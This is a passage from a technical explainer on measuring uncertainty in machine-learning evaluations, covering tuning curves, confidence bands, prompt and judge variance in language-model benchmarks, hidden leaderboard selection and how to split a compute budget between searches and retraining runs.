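The bias can reverse a comparison if it affects one method more than the other. Tang and colleagues tuned two document classifiers, a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) and an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word). They fitted smooth distributions to the results and treated these as the true distributions to simulate thousands of searches. The LSTM was harder to tune but performed better after enough trials. With logs of 25 trials, the average plug-in curve wrongly showed the perceptron ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

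Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that bias is only part of an estimator's error. In their simulations with logs of 30 trials, the unbiased estimate varied most from one log to the next, while the plug-in estimate had the lowest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. They also drew logs of 15 to 30 trials from 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers. The unbiased formula more often ranked first the classifier that was worse in the full data.

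That last test put the unbiased formula at a disadvantage because it always set the budget equal to the length of the log. The unbiased estimate is then the highest score in the log, as the table's last row shows, so it depends entirely on one lucky or unlucky trial. The two formulas nearly agree when the log is much longer than the budget, and with 100 trials their curves looked roughly the same. A researcher who wants to report the expected best of 10 trials should therefore run many more than 10, so that the choice of formula hardly matters.

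### Why the bootstrap fails

Neither formula gives a margin of error. The bootstrap works well for an average over test examples, but it is a poor way to get a margin of error here because every resample consists of scores already in the log, so its best score cannot exceed the best one observed. With the five scores above, no bootstrap interval can extend above 81, even if another search would often find a score of 84.

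The rule for the best of $k$ shows how often this matters. Suppose the log has 50 trials and the target is the median best of 20, the score $m$ at which $F(m)^{20}=0.5$. The probability that all 50 observed scores fall below $m$ is

$$F(m)^{50}=0.5^{50/20}\approx 0.18.$$

In those 18% of cases, the whole bootstrap interval lies below the median, so a nominal 95% interval can contain the median at most 82% of the time. For the expected best, Tang and colleagues found in simulations with 50 trials that actual coverage dropped to about 70% at a budget of 20.

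Raising $F$ to a power magnifies small errors near the top of the distribution. Suppose the best score in the log is really at the 98th percentile. The plug-in estimate puts it at the 100th, an error of only 0.02. But the probability that the best of 50 trials is no better than that score is really $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, while the plug-in estimate is 100%.

### Confidence bands

Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, avoid resampling by finding a lower and an upper limit for the whole function $F$ and raising both to the power $k$. If the original limits hold for $F$, the raised limits hold for $F^k$, because raising numbers between 0 and 1 to the same power keeps them in order. Reading the median off each raised limit gives a band that contains the median tuning curve at every budget at once, with the stated probability.

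The simplest limits come from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which says how far the observed share of scores can plausibly be from the true $F$ at any point. With $n$ trials and 95% confidence, the margin is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}},$$

or 0.196 for $n=48$. The median best of $k$ trials is the score at which $F$ equals $0.5^{1/k}$. For three trials this is 0.794, so the estimate is the lowest observed score with at least 79.4% of the log at or below it. The limits come from the same calculation after adding or subtracting 0.196. With the 48 scores ranked from lowest (1) to highest (48), the results are:

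| Trials in the search | Lower limit | Estimated median best | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15th score | 24th score | 34th score |
| 3 | 29th score | 39th score | 48th score |
| 10 | 36th score | 45th score | none |

For searches of four or more trials, this band has no upper limit short of a perfect score, so it is uninformative at the upper end, which matters most for a tuned model. At the highest observed score, the lower limit for $F$ is only 0.804, and $0.804^4$ is already below one half.

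The margin of 0.196 is unnecessarily wide at the highest scores. If the scores come from any continuous distribution, the true value of $F$ at the $i$-th lowest of $n$ scores follows a Beta$(i,\,n+1-i)$ distribution. For 48 trials, its standard deviation is 0.07 at the middle scores but only 0.02 at the highest. A constant margin of 0.196 is therefore less than three standard deviations in the middle and nearly ten at the top. Lourie and colleagues use a band by Learned-Miller and DeStefano whose width varies so that it is equally likely to fail at every point. At 80% confidence with 48 trials, the constant-margin band gives a useful upper limit for searches of up to four trials, and the variable-width band does so for up to seven or eight.

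Lourie and colleagues found that even the tighter band, at 80% confidence, requires a log with about 6.25 times as many trials as the largest search for which the researcher wants an upper limit. For a 20-trial search like the one in the review study, that is 125 trials.

They recommend the median curve over the mean curve. The median is easy to interpret because half of all searches do better and half do worse. The mean depends on how good the rare best scores might be, so its upper limit can be infinite if the score has no maximum.

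### Comparing DeBERTa with its successor

Lourie and colleagues tested the method on DeBERTa, a language model from 2021, and DeBERTaV3, its 2023 successor. They trained both on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tuned five hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data (epochs). For the main comparison they used 48 trials per model and 80% bands.

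Requiring that two bands not overlap at all would be too strict, so they tentatively suggest three grades of evidence:

- *Weak*: one model's band excludes the other model's estimated curve.
- *Fair*: each band excludes the other model's curve.
- *Strong*: the bands do not overlap.

The condition has to hold over a substantial part of the curve, not only at a single point. By this standard, they found strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 was better, and concluded that it was better at all budgets. The 48 trials alone cannot support that conclusion, because DeBERTa's band has no useful upper limit beyond about eight trials. However, they also ran 1,024 trials per model, enough for useful upper limits up to about 160 trials, and the results were largely the same.

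The grades are a rule of thumb and do not correspond to fixed error rates. If two independent bands each have 80% confidence, there is a 36% chance that at least one misses its true curve. A miss does not necessarily change the verdict, but a researcher making an important claim should use a higher confidence level and more trials.

The same method can show whether a hyperparameter is worth tuning. Lourie and colleagues compared searches that varied the number of epochs from one to four with searches that kept the default of three. After adjusting for computation, they found weak evidence that keeping the default was better.

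A simulation can check the bands because the true curve is known. Lourie and colleagues fitted smooth distributions to the 1,024 trials, drew new logs of 48 trials from those distributions, and counted how often the band contained the whole median curve. This coverage matched the stated confidence level in every case they tried.

### A formula for the best scores

These bands need so many trials because they assume almost nothing about the scores. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, learn more from a small number of trials by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of good scores.

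Near the best configuration, a smooth loss behaves like a bowl, rising with the square of the distance from the lowest point. The configurations within $\delta$ of the lowest loss therefore lie within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$ in each direction that affects the loss. If there are $\gamma$ such directions, these configurations fill a volume proportional to $\delta^{\gamma/2}$. Random search samples a small region almost evenly, so the share of trials that land there is proportional to the same quantity. Leaving seeds aside, the distribution of good losses is

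$$F(y)=\left(\frac{y-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2},\qquad \alpha\le y\le\beta.$$

Adding normally distributed noise for the seed gives the noisy quadratic distribution. It has four parameters:

- $\alpha$ is the average loss of the best possible configuration.
- $\beta$ is the loss at which the noiseless formula reaches 1. For a given $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, a lower $\beta$ means that more trials land near the optimum.
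- $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds.

For scores such as accuracy, where higher is better, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ swap roles.

The effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$, determines how quickly random search improves. Without seed noise, the gap between the median best loss after $k$ trials and $\alpha$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $k^{-2/\gamma}$. Doubling the number of trials cuts the gap to a quarter when $\gamma=1$ and to a half when $\gamma=2$, but only to 71% when $\gamma=4$.

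With seed noise, the best observed loss can fall below $\alpha$, because a long search eventually combines a good configuration with a lucky seed. An estimate of $\alpha$ is therefore a better guide than the best observed loss to what the best configuration can reliably achieve.

### Testing the formula

The researchers trained 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings: a Llama language model with 33 million parameters, DeBERTaV3 on MultiNLI, and the image classifier ResNet18 on ImageNet. They fitted the distribution only to scores better than a threshold, which they chose by eye. These scores came from 44% of the configurations for Llama, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. The fitted curves stayed within the 95% bands in all three settings.

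These shares are large enough for the formula to cover nearly the whole tuning curve. Even at 34%, the best of two trials is more likely than not to exceed the threshold. But the good fit is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers judged it on the same data they used to choose the threshold and fit the parameters.

Their check of the noise assumption was more independent. They retrained eight ResNet18 configurations, ranging from poor to the best found, 128 times each. The scores were close to normally distributed for all but the worst configuration, and the standard deviation stayed at about 0.12 percentage points from the third-worst configuration upward. The runs described earlier that split into successes and failures do not fit this pattern, so the formula may not suit models that are barely able to learn a task.

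The effective number of hyperparameters was much smaller than the number tuned. It was about 1 of the five tuned for both versions of DeBERTa, and about 2 of the seven tuned for ResNet18 and for an older and a newer image classifier. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the effective number depends more on the search space than on the architecture, although in the later experiments described above it also fell as language models grew.

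To test extrapolation, they drew 48 trials from each set of 1,024 and refitted the distribution. The assumption-free bands had no upper limit beyond about 8 trials, while the formula's bands continued past 48. In these examples, the formula's bands were narrower but contained the true curve wherever the assumption-free ones did. The formula's estimated curves were hardly more accurate, because both methods err in the same way when the 48 trials are unrepresentative.

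Three examples are too few to show how often the narrower bands are right. If the thresholds kept about the same share of the scores as in the full data, each fit estimated four parameters from only 16 to 27 scores. The method is promising for planning a longer search, but a close comparison between two models should not depend on it until someone has measured its coverage over many short logs.

### Random search only

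All these calculations require independent trials. In Bayesian or manual search, each choice depends on earlier results, so the scores do not come from one fixed distribution and $F(y)^k$ does not apply. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, for example, combined random search with an adaptive method, so the formula would not apply to all of its trials together.

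For an adaptive method, the researcher must repeat the whole search to see how its results vary. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* shows this variation as intervals on its tuning curves. Some time-saving methods can still meet the requirement. Hyperband, which stops unpromising training runs early, does so if the researcher fixes the stopping thresholds in advance.

The tighter bands also need continuous scores for their coverage to be exact. Accuracy on 2,000 development reviews changes in steps of 0.05 percentage points, so ties are possible. A band based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is slightly tighter than the simple one above, remains valid with ties but may be wider than necessary.

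### Dependence on the search space

A tuning curve depends on the search space as well as the method. Widening a range to include useless values makes good configurations rarer, as noted earlier for the language-model experiments. Narrowing the range to exclude those values makes the same method look easier to tune.

Established methods have an advantage when every method gets the same number of trials, because years of experience have narrowed their usual search ranges. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that equal trials therefore do not make a comparison fair, and say there may be no simple way to make it fair. Readers can at least judge the ranges if a paper states them, but in a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, Dodge and colleagues found that only 8% reported the search bounds and 10% the number of trials.

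### Development scores and test scores

Tuning curves usually show development scores, which overestimate the performance of the selected configuration because of selection bias. They also hold the development set fixed, so they leave out the variation that would come from selecting on different examples.

Bajgar and colleagues give a version for test scores. The researcher ranks the trials by development score, as before, but averages their test scores. If the five trials in the worked example had test scores of 69, 73, 74, 78 and 79, the expected test score of the better of two would be

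$$0.04\times69+0.12\times73+0.20\times74+0.28\times78+0.36\times79=76.6,$$

compared with 78.0 on the development set. This means scoring every trial on the test set, which is safe only if the researcher does not use those scores to choose anything.

A longer search improves the test score more when development scores predict test scores well. When Bajgar and colleagues trained two models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the rank correlation between development and test scores was 0.10 for one model and 0.18 for the other, so picking the seed with the best development score gained almost nothing. When they varied the hyperparameters of one of the models, which answers questions about children's books, the correlation was 0.83. The average test accuracy of the configuration with the best development score then rose from 61.3% with one trial to 63.3% with five, but only to 63.5% with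 twenty.

With enough trials, the test score can even fall. Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026), in *Beyond Foundation Models*, ran random searches of different lengths for three models of tabular data (data in rows and columns) on 51 datasets. They measured how often the winner of each search beat the winner of a 200-trial search on test data. This win rate peaked at 50% to 53%, depending on the model, for searches of 500 to 750 trials, and was 49% to 51% for searches of 4,000. They attribute this small decline to overfitting the development data. A tuning curve of development scores could not have shown the decline, because the best development score never falls as a search continues. On that curve, the 4,000-trial searches would have looked better than the 200-trial ones, although they were about equally good on test data.

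## Prompts, decoding settings and judges as hyperparameters

Many evaluations now test a finished language model without any training. The evaluator still has to choose a prompt (the instruction that goes with each test question), a temperature (how much randomness the model uses in picking each word) and an answer format. Open-ended tasks often also need a judge, a second language model that grades the answers. These choices are hyperparameters because the evaluator fixes them before the test. A common way to choose them is to try a few on a handful of examples and keep whatever works best. The published interval then accounts only for variation in the test items, not for the choice of hyperparameters.

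*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompting methods on six language models. Two of the methods searched for prompts automatically, using 16 and 13 trials, and scored the candidates on 35 to 100 development questions. For a model that is right 75% of the time, a score from 35 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best-scoring prompt can easily be best by chance.

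### Two models and five prompts

Two models from early 2025 show how much the choice can matter. Aali and colleagues tested both on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of reasoning:

| Prompt | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's usual prompt | 77.1 | 76.3 | −0.8 |
| Same instruction, different layout | 78.4 | 77.7 | −0.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 76.2 | 79.7 | +3.5 |
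| Reasoning, examples from random search | 76.5 | 80.1 | +3.6 |
| Reasoning, prompt from Bayesian search | 76.1 | 80.6 | +4.5 |

o3 Mini ranks above Claude with either of the first two prompts and below it with any of the others. Each score has an interval of roughly ±3 points, which covers variation across test items but not the choice of prompt.

Claude's leads over o3 Mini on the five prompts fall into two tight groups, depending on whether the prompt includes a request for reasoning. The models are about level without the request, and Claude is ahead by about 4 points with it. The request mostly helps Claude because o3 Mini reasons before answering either way. Treating the request as a fixed condition and reporting both results is more informative than treating the five prompts as a random sample of acceptable ones, which would give Claude an average lead of 2.0 points with a 95% interval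 of ±3.2 and leave the comparison undecided.

Aali and colleagues found that model rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks when they evaluated each model with its best prompt. They chose that prompt by its test score, which adds some selection bias.

### Random, fixed or tuned

A researcher can treat a setting as a source of variance if somebody repeating the evaluation could change it without changing the claim. If the claim is that model A answers questions of this kind better than model B, another wording of the same instruction would test it equally well. The wording is then a random draw from the acceptable alternatives, and the interval should include its variance. If the claim names the setting, as in "with this published prompt at temperature 0", the setting is fixed and adds no variance. The intervals in VANTAGE-Bench are correct for a claim that names the prompt, because they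 hold each model's prompt fixed.

If users will tune the prompt for each model, the quantity to estimate is the average test score over repeated tunings, each with new development examples. The spread of scores across all acceptable prompts would overstate the uncertainty, just as the spread across a whole search space does for a trained model.

Researchers also differ on whether to treat judges as random or fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats test items and prompt wordings as random but judges and temperatures as fixed, because researchers usually choose a judge deliberately. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, treats judges as random if the result should hold for any capable model, and as fixed if one particular panel is the measuring instrument.

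Choosing prompt wordings at random requires a rule for which wordings are acceptable. Messing requires every variant to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Under this rule, the five prompts in the table are not interchangeable. Kishore recommends fixing the grading criteria, varying only irrelevant features, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before collecting data.

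### Prompt effects that come from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring programs that mark correct answers wrong when the model phrases them unexpectedly. They tested seven models with 12 prompts on six benchmarks. Under conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model decided whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For four open models, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

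The improvement was smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. On a mathematics benchmark, a carefully written scoring program did as well as the judge. A researcher who finds a large prompt effect should therefore read some of the answers marked wrong before attributing the effect to the model. The finding doesn't explain the MMLU-Pro example, where the prompts differed in whether they asked for reasoning.

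The wording of a judge's prompt can also change its grades. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five wordings of each grading instruction, for 825 conditions in total. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 when an identical prompt was repeated and 0.80 among human graders who received the different wordings. The judges averaged 0.40 across wordings in the breakdown by task and model, but the paper's overall summary gives 0.24.

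Different wordings of a judge prompt can disagree on individual answers without changing the ranking of models, because a stricter wording may lower every model's score. Rankings reversed on SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, but not on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Averaging over wordings made the judgments more stable. A selective version achieved 86% of the improvement at about twice the cost of a single prompt, while full averaging cost five times as much.

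### Measuring the hidden error

Messing uses variance components to analyse the whole evaluation, including prompts, judges and repeated runs. One experiment used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which funded the work. Three judges graded 141 responses from four language models, with five prompt wordings and eight repeats. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge added 12.4%. The wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%.

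In this experiment and another on political content, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than the one that included these sources. If errors are roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval based on the usual standard error would contain the target, an average over judges and prompts in general, only 44% to 64% of the time. The corrected interval is too wide for a claim about these three judges alone. The judge component is also uncertain because it is estimated from only three judges, the same weakness as the three values of λ in the summarization study.

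The usual interval left out much less of the uncertainty on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings, and all the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance. Differences between questions, which the usual interval covers, made up about 80%.

Collecting more data can make an interval less reliable when it is based on a single judge and prompt wording. Messing used three judges and five prompt wordings to grade 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. When a simulated researcher used one judge and one wording, the 95% interval had reasonable coverage of the average across all judges and wordings with 100 comparisons per model, but only 78% coverage with 2,000. The additional comparisons had narrowed the interval around the average for that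 one judge and wording, which differed from the overall average.

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools. Its prompt is part of a harness that also includes the tools and the program that calls the model repeatedly. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, and its published intervals reflect only variation between repeated attempts at those tasks. These intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. After Messing added variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

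### How many prompts, judges and runs

As with human raters, the variance components from a small pilot study can show whether more wordings, more judges or more runs would improve precision most. For AILuminate, Messing projected that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Going up to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

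Kishore's tutorial works through the same calculation for 120 short written requests by learners of English. Three models grade each request under four wordings, five times each, for 7,200 ratings. The data are simulated, so the numbers illustrate the method and can't tell anybody how many prompts a real study needs. The coefficient below is the share of variance that comes from real differences between the requests, when the aim is to rank them:

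| Prompts | Models | Runs | Calls per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Repeated runs with one prompt and one model agreed very well, with a coefficient of 0.91 to 0.94, but this does not measure agreement across prompts or models. Treating the three models as a fixed panel raises the coefficient for four prompts and one run from 0.93 to 0.98, because their disagreements with other possible judges no longer count as error.

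The tutorial also shows that three models give only a rough estimate of how much models in general differ in strictness. The variance in strictness between models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. In standard deviations, the interval runs from 0.14 to 2.0 points on a scale of 0 to 5. More ratings from the same three models would hardly narrow it. Differences in strictness don't matter when scores are used only to rank the requests, since a strict model is strict with all of them, but they do matter when scores are compared with a pass mark. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write, and limiting the claim to the models tested if no others are available.

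In an earlier study with real data, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two people and seven AI systems grade 120 essays in Chinese. The human scores were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability.

Repeated runs are more useful when the evaluator needs a verdict on each item, not just an average. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each safety prompt from a small Llama model, varying the seed and temperature. A single response matched the majority verdict for its prompt 92.5% of the time, and three responses were enough to reach 95%.

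### What more test items cannot fix

Kishore's calculation measures how reliably judges rank pieces of writing. A benchmark usually has to rank systems, so Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes the system the object of measurement. The study analyses about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompt configurations. With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and one run, the error variance of a system's score relative to the others is

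$$\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma_e^2+\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_j n_i}.$$

The component $\sigma_{si}^2$ measures how far different items favour different systems, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ does the same for judges. The last term contains the three-way interaction and run-to-run noise. A judge's general strictness cancels, as it did in Kishore's rankings. The first term does not contain $n_i$, so if a judge has a taste for one system's style, more questions only measure that taste more precisely. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability therefore can't exceed

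$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems. Anand's components for MT-Bench items, graded from 0 to 5 by a pool of nine judges, give the smallest difference between two systems that would be significant at the 5% level:

| Items | Judges | Calls per system | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.51 |
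| Unlimited | 1 | – | 0.47 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.37 |

Five judges on 30 items do better than one judge on any number of items. With a budget of 120 calls per system, the best split on MT-Bench is 30 items and four judges. With 1,080 calls, it is 108 items and ten judges. A single run is best at every budget Anand examined.

The ceiling on reliability depends on which judges a researcher would accept. With all nine judges, which include one deliberately weak model and one outdated one, the ceiling for MT-Bench is 0.60. With six current judges it is 0.80, the conventional threshold for good reliability. The six-judge ceilings for two other public benchmarks are 0.83 and 0.92. Anand treats the six-judge results as the main ones, and by those results one judge is sometimes enough.

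Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. Their median was 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale, and all were below the 0.54-point threshold for one judge and the benchmark's usual 80 items. That threshold treats the choice of judge as random. If a paper claims only that one named judge scores its system higher, that judge's scoring tendencies are part of what the claim covers, and the same variance components give a threshold of about 0.25, still above the median improvement. Both thresholds come from a generic grading instruction, and MT-Bench's own template separates systems somewhat better.

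Changing the question can help more than adding judges. When Anand asked judges to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a score, the ceiling rose to 0.99, though this test included only 11 systems. Pairwise judging also introduced a bias toward the answer shown first, which won 8.6 percentage points more often than it did when shown second. This bias is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind, so an evaluator should present every pair in both orders.

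### Bad prompts

One can reasonably object that averaging over bad prompts measures nothing useful. In Messing's MMLU experiment, a fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the program cut them off. Counting these as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. The average would then have depended heavily on a mistake that any careful researcher would correct.

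The objection is right about that prompt, but it doesn't justify choosing the prompt with the best scores. Messing excluded that prompt because it broke the rule about answer formats, a reason that would apply whatever the scores were. Dropping a prompt because a model scored badly with it is tuning on the test set. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that selecting from about 40 prompts per task could put any of six embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers) in first place, including models that came last under the default.

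An average can also hide how often an acceptable rewording changes an answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends three measures that keep this information. A question that a model answers correctly under three of five wordings counts as 0 for strict accuracy, 0.6 for expected accuracy and 1 for best-case accuracy. As a researcher adds wordings, strict accuracy can only fall and best-case accuracy can only rise, so a paper needs to state how many wordings it used.

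Averaging over prompts and judges can't remove errors that they all share. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared 16 language models' ratings of primary-school mathematics lesson transcripts with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance in the mismatch between ratings and learning. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and combining their ratings made the mismatch worse.

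### The best of several variants

Model developers can also select among finished models. Chatbot Arena turns users' votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many variants there privately and publish only the best score. In March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the site. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

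To measure the effect of chance, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had an interval of about ±20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that published only the higher rating would benefit from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

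The expected gain from luck again follows the formula for the highest of $n$ scores. For 27 independent variants of equal quality, it is about two standard errors. Messing projects a gain of 10 rating points if each variant has 3,464 human votes, the median for a newly launched model. If one AI judge with one prompt replaced the voters, the projected gain would be 41 points, because more comparisons do not reduce the noise from the judge and prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompt wordings would reduce the projected gain to 7 points.

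Any gain well beyond 10 points from human votes would mostly reflect real differences between the variants, at least in what Arena users prefer. Choosing the better variant is then an ordinary search, and its rating is nearly correct. The comparison is still unfair to a competitor who submitted only one variant. The rating can also mislead users if the company releases a different variant, and Singh and colleagues found that the site did not guarantee that the released and rated variants matched.

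Outsiders usually can't know how many variants a company tried, so *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden tries there could be before chance plausibly explains a published lead. The first-place model on the original Open LLM Leaderboard was 2.61 standard errors ahead of its comparison model. If the two models were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur about 0.5% of the time with one try, but about 12% of the time with the best of 27 independent tries.

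Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores are correlated. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 variants require the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on the strength of the correlation. With correlations of 0.42 to 0.56, the first-place claim holds for 13 to 17 hidden variants but not for 27. To hold for 27, it would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates.

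Hidden selection hardly matters for most leaderboard claims, because the leads are too small to be significant anyway. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers, and in 391 of them the lead was not significant even if the provider had tested only one model. For the few larger leads, they suggest that leaderboards publish the number of candidates and a record of how the provider chose them before seeing any benchmark results. An outsider could not estimate the correlation between candidates' scores from the number alone, but could do so with every candidate's score on each test item.

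## What to do when compute or time is short

A researcher usually has enough compute and time to repeat the review study's 20-trial search a few times, but often not enough to repeat a 200-trial search for a large network. The researcher still has several options, some of which require no training, but the claim in the paper has to match the experiment that was run.

### No further training

The researcher in the review study can keep the interval of ±1.6, as long as the paper states that the interval is conditional on the finished classifier and does not include variation from new seeds or new searches.

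The researcher should also publish the search space, the scale used for sampling each hyperparameter, the number of trials (including failed ones), and the configuration and score of every trial. Others can use this log to draw tuning curves with confidence bands or to fit the mixed-effects models of Hagmann and colleagues. The log should include the search's own seed, which is easy to overlook. Bouthillier and colleagues found that their library for Bayesian search had no seed setting, so they set Python's and NumPy's global seeds instead.

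Few studies release complete logs. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* comes with the scores and hyperparameters of every trained policy. Of the eight earlier studies in its comparison table, two released all of this information and one released part of it.

If the search was random and the researcher saved the trained models, the researcher can also use the log to estimate search variation roughly. The 20 trials of the review study can be split into four independent searches of five trials. The researcher picks the model with the best development score in each group, scores those four models on the test set, and looks at the spread. A 200-trial log gives ten searches of 20 trials. All the groups share the same training and development data, so the spread leaves out variation due to the particular sample of development examples. It also describes searches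 shorter than the one in the paper. The test scores must not influence which model the researcher reports.

### A few more training runs

With ten more training runs, the researcher can keep the winning configuration and change the seed, the data order and the split together each time. This is the fixed-search estimator described earlier, which estimates configuration accuracy. Under the review study's invented variances, the ten scores would give an interval of about ±0.7 points. Their average would have a margin of ±1.5 points as an estimate of pipeline accuracy, because all ten runs depend on one search. If only the seed changed, that margin would be ±2.1 points.

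Ninety further runs would reduce the uncertainty only from ±1.5 to ±1.4, so after about ten runs it is better to put further compute toward a second search.

Drawing each training set with replacement, as Bouthillier and colleagues did, lets the researcher choose any number of splits without changing the size of the training set, which cross-validation does not allow. The new test sets should contain only examples that the search never used, so the researcher should set aside a large pool of examples before tuning. The researcher can then report the score as, for example, an average over ten retrainings of a configuration found by one 20-trial search.

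### Dividing a budget between searches and runs

A researcher who can afford several searches has to decide how many times to retrain each winner. Suppose there are $n$ searches of $T$ trials, with $m$ final runs after each. As before, $\sigma_H^2$ is the variance between searches and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between runs after the same search. The total budget $B$ and the variance of the overall average are

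$$B=n(T+m),\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma_H^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm}.$$

Replacing $n$ with $B/(T+m)$ and multiplying out gives

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac1B\left(T\sigma_H^2+\sigma_R^2+m\,\sigma_H^2+\frac{T\sigma_R^2}{m}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One rises with $m$ and the other falls, and their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$m=\sqrt{T\,\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_H^2}}.$$

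With 200 trials per search and a run variance three times the search variance, $m$ is $\sqrt{600}$, or about 24. A total of 2,240 training runs then allows ten searches with 24 final runs each, and the variance of the average is $0.11\,\sigma_H^2$. The ideal estimator, with one final run per search, would allow 11 searches within the same total and have a variance of $0.36\,\sigma_H^2$. After 200 trials, another 23 training runs add little compute and remove most of the run noise.

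The ratio of 3 is an assumption, though a reasonable one. The rough figures given earlier for the five tasks of Bouthillier and colleagues imply a ratio of about 4 if their components add up. Fortunately, a wrong guess does little damage:

| True ratio of run to search variance | Best number of runs per search | Extra variance from using 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 5% |
| 1 | 14 | 2% |
| 3 | 24 | 0% |
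| 10 | 45 | 6% |
| 30 | 77 | 31% |

For the review study, with 20 trials per search, the formula gives six runs. Comparing two methods on the same test sets cancels much of the item noise, which reduces the best number of runs to four.

To get an interval, the researcher averages the runs within each search and treats the resulting $n$ averages as the data. Their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$ is the standard error, and the multiplier comes from the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Treating all $nm$ scores as independent would repeat the mistake of the fixed-search estimator. The table below shows five ways of spending 120 training runs on the review study, again assuming independent test sets:

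| Searches | Runs after each | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.71 | cannot be calculated |
| 2 | 40 | 0.51 | ±6.4 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.42 | ±1.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.38 | ±1.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.38 | ±1.0 |

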